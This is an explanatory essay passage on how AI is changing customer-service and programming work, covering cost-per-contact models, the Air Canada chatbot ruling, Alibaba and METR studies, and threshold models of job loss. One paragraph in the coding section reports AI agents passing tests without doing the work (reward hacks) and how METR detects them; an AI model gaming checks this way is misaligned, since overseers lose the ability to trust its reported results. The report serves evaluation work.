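### What each contact costs

A firm can compare AI with its own staff by adding up three costs:

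cost per contact = AI cost + escalation rate × human cost + error rate × cost of an error

The escalation rate is the share of contacts that end up with a person. The error rate is the share that leave the customer with a wrong answer. The cost of an error includes refunds, repeat calls and lost business. The table gives a made-up example in which the AI escalates 40% of contacts. Each of those costs $7 for a person to handle instead of $6, because they first have to read what the customer and the AI have said.

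| | People only | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $0 | $1.00 |
| People | $6.00 | $2.80 (40% × $7) |
| Errors | $0.40 (1% × $40) | $0.80 (2% × $40) |
| Total | $6.40 | $4.60 |

AI saves $1.80 per customer service contact even though it doubles the number of errors. It would stop saving money if more than 6.5% of contacts ended in an error.

The firm can lower the error rate by escalating more contacts, though not by reviewing answers more carefully, and it can use the same rule as for doubtful invoices. Paying a person $7 to take over is worthwhile if the AI has more than a 17.5% chance of making a $40 mistake. For a $400 mistake, the cutoff is 1.75%, so the firm might send everyone who asks about a large payment straight to a person.

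The saving also depends on wages. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that American call-centre workers earn an average of $2,866 a month, while those in the Philippines earn about $243 to $1,948. If each worker handles 1,000 contacts a month, wages come to $2.87 per contact in the United States and between 24 cents and $1.95 in the Philippines.

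Leaving errors and overheads aside, an AI that costs $1 per contact and resolves 60% of contacts saves money only where a person would cost more than $1.67 per contact. It would therefore save money in the United States, but not in place of lower-paid Philippine agents. If the AI's cost fell to 10 cents, the threshold would fall to 17 cents, and the AI would be cheaper than even the lowest-paid of those agents. Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on technology, warns in *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* that the cost of running AI can cancel out the savings on staff.

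### When an error comes back to the firm

In the example, the firm pays the full $40 for each error. If only one in four wronged customers demanded a refund and the others absorbed the loss, an error would cost the firm $10 on average, and AI would save it money as long as fewer than 23% of contacts ended in an error.

A legal ruling can shift some of that cost back to the firm. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a claim by Jake Moffatt against Air Canada. Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot answered that travellers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, published elsewhere on its website, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

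Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was tiny for an airline. But a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question. If 1,000 travellers had relied on the answer Moffatt got and each had won about C$650 in damages, as he did, the airline would have owed about C$650,000. Most people don't sue over such amounts, so firms still bear only part of the cost of these errors. Even so, Forrester expects many contact centres to automate less than projected, because they won't be ready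 to hand over work that involves regulatory, safety or financial liability.

### Why jobs fall more slowly than contacts

AI tends to resolve the simplest contacts first, which leaves people with the longer ones. Suppose a firm gets 100,000 contacts a month. Half take a person four minutes each, 30,000 take eight minutes and 20,000 take 20 minutes. The table shows how much work remains for people as AI takes over more contacts, starting with the shortest.

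| Resolved by AI | Average length of the rest | Staff hours | Fall in staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.4 minutes | 14,000 | – |
| 25% | 9.9 minutes | 12,333 | 12% |
| 50% | 12.8 minutes | 10,667 | 24% |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 6,667 | 52% |
| 90% | 20 minutes | 3,333 | 76% |

When the AI resolves half of the contacts, the firm needs only 24% fewer staff hours. If the remaining contacts also took 15% longer, because customers arrived annoyed or had to repeat themselves, the saving would fall to 12%. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the same pattern, with AI taking routine calls and leaving agents with problems that take longer.

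Later improvements save many more hours per percentage point. Going from 80% to 90% frees as many hours as going from zero to 50%. Small job losses while AI handles the easy contacts are therefore weak evidence that later losses will be small too.

### From helping agents to replacing them

Early systems avoided unchecked answers by suggesting replies to an agent, who could change them before the customer saw them. In the best-known study of this arrangement, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer support agents. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the team could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) notes in its summary of the study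 that newer and less-skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced gained little. Agents with the assistant were also less likely to quit.

Resolving 14% more issues per hour means spending about 12% less time on each. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, similarly found that agents with an AI assistant worked faster and got higher ratings, and that the lowest-rated agents improved most. Customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. In both cases, a person still took part in every conversation, which limits how much labour such a tool can save.

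Alibaba also tested an AI that talks to customers directly. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Alibaba's Taobao shopping site in August 2024. The company randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise the AI while it handled standardised requests. They could take over a chat at any time, and a monitoring program transferred chats to them when the AI could not handle the request or the customer was getting frustrated. The other workers handled all their chats themselves.

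The team compared the AI's chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start. Customers rated chats from one to five.

| How the AI's chat ended | Share | Length | Rating | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Program escalated a problem beyond the AI | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
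| Worker stepped in | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |
| Program escalated a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |

Workers could rescue a chat when the AI lacked the ability to solve the problem, though it took longer than if they had handled it from the start. They did much worse once the customer was frustrated. In those chats they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of satisfying such customers and that handing chats over earlier would help. In effect, the firm relied on customers' anger to detect the AI's errors, and by then it was often too late to repair the damage.

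The comparisons in the table are less reliable than the experiment as a whole. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but it didn't randomize which customers became frustrated, and some of those chats might have gone badly with a person too. The chat lengths also include the AI's part of the conversation, so they don't show how long the worker spent. And counting the customers who come back within a week misses those who give up or never discover that an answer was wrong.

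Overall, the average chat became only 3.2% shorter. Chats of the kind the AI could attempt became 17% shorter, but they made up only 5.8% of the sample, and the AI finished about 2% of a typical worker's chats without help. Customers gave slightly higher ratings to the chats that the supervising workers still handled entirely themselves, probably because the workers could give them more attention. Models have improved greatly since August 2024, and some firms now report that AI resolves most of their chats.

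### How many jobs have gone

The broadest recent count comes from the research firm Gartner, which surveyed 275 customer service leaders in July and August 2026. Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports that 21% of them had reduced their number of human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If the organisations were all the same size, that would be a loss of about 3.5% of agents across the group.

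The share of firms cutting staff has hardly changed in a year. When Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 leaders in October 2025, 20% had reduced staffing because of AI, and 55% had kept it stable while handling more customers. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of organisations in the 2026 survey had got the return they expected from AI. According to Outsource Accelerator, Gartner also found that AI tools save service employees about 5.5 hours a week, but that employees often spend that time double-checking the AI's output, taking longer breaks or doing minor tasks.

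These figures may understate job losses. In the 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, which reduces staff only as people leave. If a quarter of a firm's agents quit each year, a freeze would shrink its team by that much in a year without any dismissals. Leaders may also leave out cuts at the outside companies they hire. An average of 62% of contact centres in consumer industries are outsourced, according to Smart Customer Service.

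Some large firms have cut much more. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Microsoft's customer service workforce, including contractors, had shrunk from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years. That figure comes from an unnamed person familiar with the company's operations, though a Microsoft executive said publicly that AI was saving the company about $750 million a year in customer service costs. Slashdot's *'AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun'*, which quotes the Bloomberg article, also says Uber cut 10% of its customer service jobs and Hyatt fired 30% of its in-house support staff for the Americas.

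The software company Salesforce made the largest cut, reducing its support staff by 44%, from about 9,000 to 5,000, according to its chief executive, Marc Benioff, in CX Dive. Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise what they can replace. Hyatt's figure covers only in-house staff, which a firm can cut by outsourcing work as well as by automating it.

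### What forecasters expect by 2030

Forecast job losses are far larger than those counted so far. Forrester's *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways* predicts that AI will eliminate 49% of current customer service jobs by 2030. Bloomberg's article on the same estimate said almost half of jobs would be "affected", which could include people who keep their jobs but do different work.

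Forrester's staffing models depend on assumptions about how many contacts AI will resolve and how many staff the remaining contacts will need. In the example with 100,000 contacts, staff hours would halve once AI resolved nearly 80% of them, so a loss of that size is possible if AI can handle all but the hardest fifth. Forrester expects the deepest cuts at centres with many simple inquiries, according to HR Dive.

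Earlier forecasts disagreed about how many jobs AI would eliminate. In late 2023, 61% of service leaders told Gartner (2024) that they expected generative AI to reduce their headcount by 5% or less through 2026. The 2026 survey is roughly in line with that. Forrester, by contrast, predicted that AI would displace 100,000 agents at the largest outsourcing companies in 2025. The advisory firm Avasant estimated that the Philippines could lose up to 300,000 outsourcing jobs to AI in five years while gaining 100,000 new ones (Slashdot, *The World's Call Center Capital Is Gripped by AI Fever*).

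Philippine call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million, according to industry figures in Rogelberg's article. The economist Torsten Slok argues there that AI makes each contact cheaper, so companies buy more of them. Work may also have moved from richer countries. Forrester reports that US job postings in customer service are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall are above it.

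The Philippine growth shows that any job losses to AI were too small to reduce the country's total. Forrester could still be right about 2025, because outsourcing companies could have replaced 100,000 agents with AI and hired others for new work. The figures end in 2025, before some of the cuts that Bloomberg described, such as Uber's. Low wages may also have protected Philippine jobs only while AI was relatively expensive.

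### Firms that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person, though the AI still handled most of the chats.

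In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI bot, then withdrew the redundancies within weeks when calls increased, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. Customers can call again when a bot's answer fails, so a bot that appears to resolve many contacts may also be creating some of the calls that staff have to take.

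The bank kept automating, though, and by May 2026 its chat platform was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an agent. UC Today's *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* reports that the bank cut hundreds of contractors at a chat-support operation in Johannesburg while adding more than 140 roles at its Australian contact centres. The early reversal was a poor guide to how many people the bank would need a year later, and the job losses fell mainly on another company's workers in another country.

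Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. In its summer survey, 7% of leaders said they had already rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to. If the 7% had all cut staff because of AI, they would make up about a third of the firms that did. Gartner's analysts fault firms for cutting staff based on what they expected AI to do, before it had been shown to work. Such a firm would have automated work without review before knowing the error rate.

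### Where AI handles nearly everything

A few firms report very high rates of automation. Nicastro's *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030* reports that AI resolves 90% of inquiries from travellers at Heathrow Airport and between 68% and 80% at the software companies Rocket Money and TeamSystem. At Anthropic, AI is involved in 96% of inquiries, but this includes those that a person finishes. Firms may also count a chat as resolved when the customer gives up. Commonwealth Bank's figure covers only chat, so it doesn't show how many customers phoned instead.

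The customer contacts that AI handles almost alone are common and quick, and mistakes in them are easy to fix. According to Outlook Business, Hyatt is automating reservation changes and receipt requests. The software can look up the booking and make the change itself, and the customer sees at once whether the new date is correct. Disputed insurance claims and suspected fraud have none of these advantages.

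No firm here has replaced nearly all of its service staff, and neither the Philippines nor the United States is close to losing nearly all of its service jobs. AP News' *AI shakes up the call center industry* (2025) puts US call-centre employment at roughly 3 million. Customers' preferences may keep some people employed even where AI gives good answers. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports another Gartner survey, of 3,566 customers, in which half said that generative AI made service easier but 87% considered it essential that they could still reach a person. A firm can meet that demand with a small team if few customers use the option, or if it deters them with long waits.

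## Coding, where tests make some checks cheap

A programmer can check an AI's code before anyone relies on it, and a computer can do much of the checking, whereas a customer usually sees a chatbot's answer before anyone has checked it. This is a large part of why AI took on so much programming so early, even though a small error can do far more harm in code than in a letter. One wrong character in a shop's software can stop it from running or make it charge every customer ten times too much.

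The easiest check comes from the compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, usually within seconds. Tests go further by running the code on cases with known answers. One test might put two $10 jumpers and a 20% discount in a shopping basket and check that the total is $16. A large shop might have 5,000 tests like this and run them all after every change, without anyone reading the change.

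Mistakes are also easier to undo in software than in most other work. If an attempt fails its tests, the programmer can throw it away before any customer sees it. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can usually reverse a bad change even after releasing it. They can also release a change to 1% of customers first and withdraw it if orders drop. But if a faulty program has deleted customers' records or paid the wrong people, restoring the old code won't repair the damage.

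Tests also helped AI get good at programming. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, so they need a way to tell which attempts succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that computers can easily verify answers in both fields. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

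### How tests make up for an unreliable AI

Suppose an AI gets 80% of changes right, and a firm's tests reject 95% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 800 correct changes and 10 wrong ones pass. Only 1.2% of the accepted changes are wrong, compared with 20% without tests. The firm discards the other 190 attempts and has the AI try again. If the firm can tolerate errors in 2% of changes, it doesn't need anyone to read the code.

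Trying again is less useful when the AI can't do the task at all. For example, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Every attempt at an impossible task is wrong, but if each has a 5% chance of passing the tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts will pass. A firm should therefore limit the number of attempts and give the task to a person after several failures.

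An AI may also pass the tests without doing the work, for example by writing code that returns the expected answer to each test and nothing useful otherwise. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such tricks, known as reward hacks. Although its scoring is automatic, several people then check the suspicious runs before it publishes a result.

### When the original program is the test

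Tests usually cover only some of what a program should do, but people who rebuild an existing program can compare their version with the original. A commercial video game is normally sold as machine instructions, without the source code its programmers wrote. Hobbyists reconstruct that code by writing a piece, compiling it, and comparing the result with the same piece of the original game. If the two match byte for byte, the new code does exactly what the old code did.

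Decompiling a video game used to take teams of volunteers years. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to do it, and decomp.dev, a site that served these projects, had announced that it would close. 404 Media reported the site's explanation in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026): AI had broken the community side of the work. The task suits AI agents because a computer can check the result against the original, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). An agent can try thousands of versions overnight without anyone having to read the failures.

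Code can pass this check by matching the original perfectly and still be hard to follow, for example because the AI has given a meaningless name to the variable that stores a character's remaining lives. That matters to someone who wants to add a level to the game, but not to someone who only wants to run it on a newer machine. Most employers can't use this check at all, because they want software that doesn't exist yet and have no original to compare it with.

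### What tests miss

Security is difficult to test because a program has to resist attacks its programmers never thought of. A test may confirm that customers can see their own orders, but it may not check whether changing the order number in the web address shows them a stranger's order.

Tests are also a poor check on whether people will be able to maintain the code. An AI might copy a shop's discount rule into twelve parts of a program, and every test would pass. When the shop changes the discount a year later, a programmer has to find all twelve copies, and if they miss one, customers will see two different prices.

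Tests are weakest at checking whether the AI built the right thing. If a shop wants its discount to apply to delivery charges as well and the AI applies it only to the goods, the code may run without errors and still be wrong. An AI that writes both the code and the tests can put the same misunderstanding into both, so someone who knows what the shop wanted has to catch the mistake.

METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically. Its newer tests show a similar difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the same generation of models does very well at coding.

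AI can help with some of what ordinary tests miss and has become very good at finding security flaws, but someone still has to deal with each one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

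Maintainers have to confirm that a flaw is real, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and persuade users to install it. Many of them are volunteers, and they have no more time for this work when a tool sends them ten times as many reports. Some flaws may be unfixed only because they were reported recently, but easier discovery has clearly shifted the work to maintainers.

### How long a task AI can complete

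METR's best-known measure of progress in software is the time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to an AI's results to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI has an even chance of success. An AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours, because task length is based on how long a skilled person takes.

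The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and they began to be too easy for newer models, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used longer, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

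A firm that wants to stop reading the AI's code needs much better than an even chance. Under METR's type of curve, the horizon at any reliability is:

horizon = 50% horizon × (chance of failure ÷ chance of success)^k

The number k measures how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures make k about 1.2. The table extends the curve to higher reliabilities and applies the same k to a model with a 27-hour horizon.

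| Required success rate | GPT-5 | A 27-hour model with the same k |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 5 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |

The lower rows are rough estimates. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The value of k also differs between models. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about an hour at 80%, a much steeper drop than GPT-5's. If the 27-hour model followed that curve, its horizon would be about two hours at 80% and 16 seconds at 99%.

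METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. If so, and if k stays at GPT-5's value, an AI that now succeeds at half of all 27-hour tasks would need about 29 more months of progress to succeed at 99% of them.

Tests can shorten that wait. If they reject 95% of wrong attempts, the AI has to succeed only 83% of the time for 99% of accepted changes to be right. It would reach that level in about ten months, a year and a half sooner than without tests. The difference would be smaller if the AI kept making mistakes that the tests couldn't catch.

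### How far to trust the horizons

The exact horizons are uncertain. Soon after METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) gave the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked at a different source of error, the estimates of how long tasks take people. Plausible mistakes in these estimates could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

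Some doublings of the time horizon are also much easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting anywhere from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A small change in a model's success rate can also move its 80% horizon a long way within the two-to-30-minute range.

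A bigger question is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. They have clear instructions, produce results a computer can score, and require little knowledge of a particular company. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says someone who knows the project might need less time.

Figures from inside OpenAI suggest that messier work is much harder for AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often agents completed work assigned by OpenAI's researchers without anyone stepping in.

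| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Extending the October figures the same way as METR's curve gives a time horizon of roughly two hours at 50% success and roughly 15 minutes at 80%. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

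Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. One extrapolation of METR's results put the 80% horizon in September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. But METR measured a 50% horizon of about 27 hours in November, so some of the gap comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's tests.

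The rest is probably real, though OpenAI's figures are also an imperfect measure of ability because its researchers choose what to delegate. They may give agents harder work as the agents improve, or learn to avoid tasks that agents handle badly. A firm deciding whether to drop human review can learn more from success rates on its own work than from any public horizon.

### What happened when programmers used AI

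The best-known trial of AI in programming found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers a total of 246 issues to work on, such as bugs to fix, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and Lijo notes that they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points.

Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on how it is averaged. METR's 19% is the slowdown on a typical issue, while the developers' total hours rose by 24%. The two can differ because a long delay adds more hours than a quick success saves. If AI halves the time spent on one hour-long issue and doubles it on another, the changes cancel out on the first measure, but the total rises from two hours to two and a half.

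The result is also uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, and a method better suited to small samples gives an interval that barely includes zero. Each issue was done only once, either with or without AI, so nobody can tell how often AI helped. Lijo calculated that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the issues or as many as 82%.

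In the trial, developers also spent an average of 14.9 minutes making fixes after review on issues done with AI, and 9.7 minutes on those done without it. This is a hint about quality. The difference could be chance, but it is what we would expect if developers had left some of the checking to reviewers.

The slowdown has since ended. In late 2025, METR ran a follow-up that included nine developers from the first trial. With AI, those nine took 18% less time on a typical issue and 25% less in total, according to Lijo.

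METR warned that the choice of developers and tasks could have biased these results. By then, people who relied on AI had little reason to join a trial that might forbid it, and participants could hold back the tasks they most wanted its help with. Either would make AI look less useful than it was. The tools have improved much since, so neither trial is a good guide to how much time AI saves now.

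### When reading becomes the bottleneck

As AI writes code faster, people can fall behind in reading it. In most software teams, a colleague reviews each change before it joins the main program. Faros AI (2025), in *The AI Productivity Paradox*, compared teams at companies that use its software to track programmers' work. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and approved 98% more changes, but review took 91% longer.

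The longer review times probably include time spent waiting for a reviewer. Bugs per developer rose by 9%, but completed tasks rose by more, so the figures don't show that each task had more bugs. Teams that adopt AI early may also differ from other teams in ways that affect all of these numbers. Still, the pattern fits what happens when code takes less effort to write but no less to read.

In October 2026, according to The Rundown AI, agents at OpenAI ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. If a person needed ten minutes to check each hour of this work, checking would take about seven and a half hours, nearly a full workday. The researchers must therefore leave much of the checking to tests and other agents, discard some work unread, or look only at the results.

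Code review can also become a nominal check, since approving a 2,000-line change takes one click whether or not the reviewer has read it.

Firms could sort code changes by risk, as they sort invoices. An AI could then correct a spelling mistake on a web page without review, while an expert would read any change to how an online shop stores passwords. But it is harder to tell which code changes are safe than which invoices are, because a small change can affect distant parts of the program.

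### From writing code to directing it

Programmers at the leading AI companies now write much less code themselves, but they are still involved. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system.

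The division of work between people and AI can change quickly. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Rundown AI, Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In one case, Claude found the fault in a broken system, repaired it and tested the repair, so the engineer only had to decide whether to put it into use when Claude asked.

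The effect on employment seems to depend on experience. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records from ADP. They found that by July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, while employment among older developers had held up or grown.

One explanation is that junior programmers' work is easier to check. They tend to get small, well-defined tasks, which are the easiest to test, while senior programmers decide what to build and judge whether a change is safe. If AI takes over the junior work and creates more of the senior work, a firm has less reason to hire beginners and more reason to keep the people who can review code.

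AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The decline began when the model behind ChatGPT had a 50% time horizon of about 36 seconds, far too short to replace a junior programmer. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and it is easier to stop hiring graduates than to dismiss experienced staff. But the study found that young workers in exposed occupations lost ground even compared with others at the same firms, which a general hiring slowdown would not fully explain.

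Experienced programmers may not stay protected. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to its most advanced agents. The median answer was 40%. Some of its researchers still complained about the agents' poor judgment and "AI slop", but one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

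## Whether jobs disappear suddenly

In translation, customer service and coding, AI has so far reduced employment over months or years, if at all. A gradual decline is compatible with threshold models, in which a small improvement in AI causes a large change in who does the work. These models make predictions about single tasks, while employment figures add up thousands of tasks at firms that switch to AI at different times.

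A threshold model predicts that the human time spent on a task changes little for years and then drops sharply. It also predicts that people will first stop reviewing work that takes long to check and does little harm when it is wrong, and will last stop reviewing work where errors do serious harm. Suppose an AI gets 40% of outputs wrong on three tasks and halves that rate every year. If a shop accepts errors in 5% of product blurbs, a bank in 1% of merger models and a hospital in one drug dose per 100,000, people can stop checking blurbs after three years, merger models after a little over five and doses after about 15.

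The model would be hard to defend if firms' records showed the hours people spend on a task falling gradually with the AI's error rate, as they do in Lijo's model, where reviewers can shorten their checks. It would also be hard to defend if hospitals stopped checking doses before shops stopped checking blurbs, because errors in doses are less tolerable. If tasks with very different tolerances all lost workers in the same month, a common cause such as a rise in interest rates would be a better explanation. A smooth fall in national employment is weak evidence either way, because thousands of sharp drops on different dates can add up to a smooth line.

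### From a task to a job

Most jobs contain several tasks, so a firm that automates one of them usually still needs the worker for the others. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas adds that the number of tasks left affects how hard a firm will try to automate the next one.

Suppose automating a task costs $10 million, and 200 people do the job it belongs to for $60,000 a year each. If it is the only task in the job that people still do, the firm saves the whole wage bill of $12 million a year and recovers its money in ten months. If it is one of 20 equal tasks, the firm saves at most $600,000 a year and needs almost 17 years to recover its money.

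Jobs with few tasks are therefore the most likely to disappear all at once. Imas gives the example of long-haul trucking, in which driving is most of the job and other people do the loading. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living. A management consultant's job has a higher exposure score but contains seven or eight tasks that depend on one another. A reader who commented on the article thought this protects consultants less than it appears to, because once AI can do all but one of their tasks, only one task is left and firms have a strong reason to automate that too.

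### How demand changes the result

As with the bank's loan applications, saving most of the time in a job can mean more workers or fewer, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 1.5%. If elasticity stays constant and the price falls in proportion to the human time in each unit, then:

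workers needed = workers before × (growth in output per worker)^(elasticity − 1)

The table applies this to a firm with 100 people who write market reports. In the last column, wages make up only half of the price, and the other half doesn't fall.

| Reports per worker | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 1.5, wages half of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
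| Twice as many | 71 | 100 | 141 | 77 |
| Ten times as many | 32 | 100 | 316 | 25 |
| No human time needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same tenfold improvement can triple the firm's staff or remove two-thirds of them. The last column shows how easily the increase in staff can fail to happen. If rent, data and sales costs stay the same, a tenfold saving in labour lowers the price by only 45%. Sales then rise about two and a half times, far less than the tenfold rise needed to keep everyone busy.

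Higher demand can't save jobs in the bottom row, where the firm no longer checks reports. Even if customers ordered a thousand times as many, this would create no work for the people who used to write them. With an elasticity of 1.5, the firm would therefore hire for years as AI improved, then need nobody once it stopped checking.

### Why a sharp drop can look like a slope

Firms often can't or don't cut staff as soon as they need fewer people. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 claims handlers suddenly needs only 600, and waits for people to leave. If 15% leave each year, it has 850 after one year, 723 after two and 614 after three. Its headcount falls gradually, but it stops hiring at once, so a sudden change is easier to see in new hires than in total employment.

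Contracts also spread out job losses. If firms buy customer service on three-year contracts that expire at different times, and all of them decide on the same day not to renew, about 3% of the work ends each month. Notice periods matter less, because a three-month notice period delays the drop by three months but doesn't spread it out.

Firms also reach the threshold at different times, because they pay different wages, handle different cases and need different amounts of proof before they trust an AI.

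### What a rising average can hide

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways AI's abilities might improve, in jumps or smoothly. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at almost everything at once.

The team started from more than 6,600 tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue, choosing those where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. It had GPT-5 write short, realistic examples of each task and gave them to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with experience in the relevant occupation then rated more than 60,000 answers on a scale of one to nine, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of seven or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

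| Quality without edits | Answers that reached it | Projected for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

AI models' success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long. The comparable slope was four times as steep on the software and research tasks that METR uses for its time horizons. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

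Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress looks like a rising tide, so it is unlikely to catch large groups of workers by surprise from one year to the next. Their projection, which they treat as an upper bound, assumes that AI keeps improving as fast as it did during the study. Even at that pace, AI would not produce nearly perfect results at average-worker quality until about 2035. But the newest models in the survey date from August 2025, so current success rates are probably higher than 70%.

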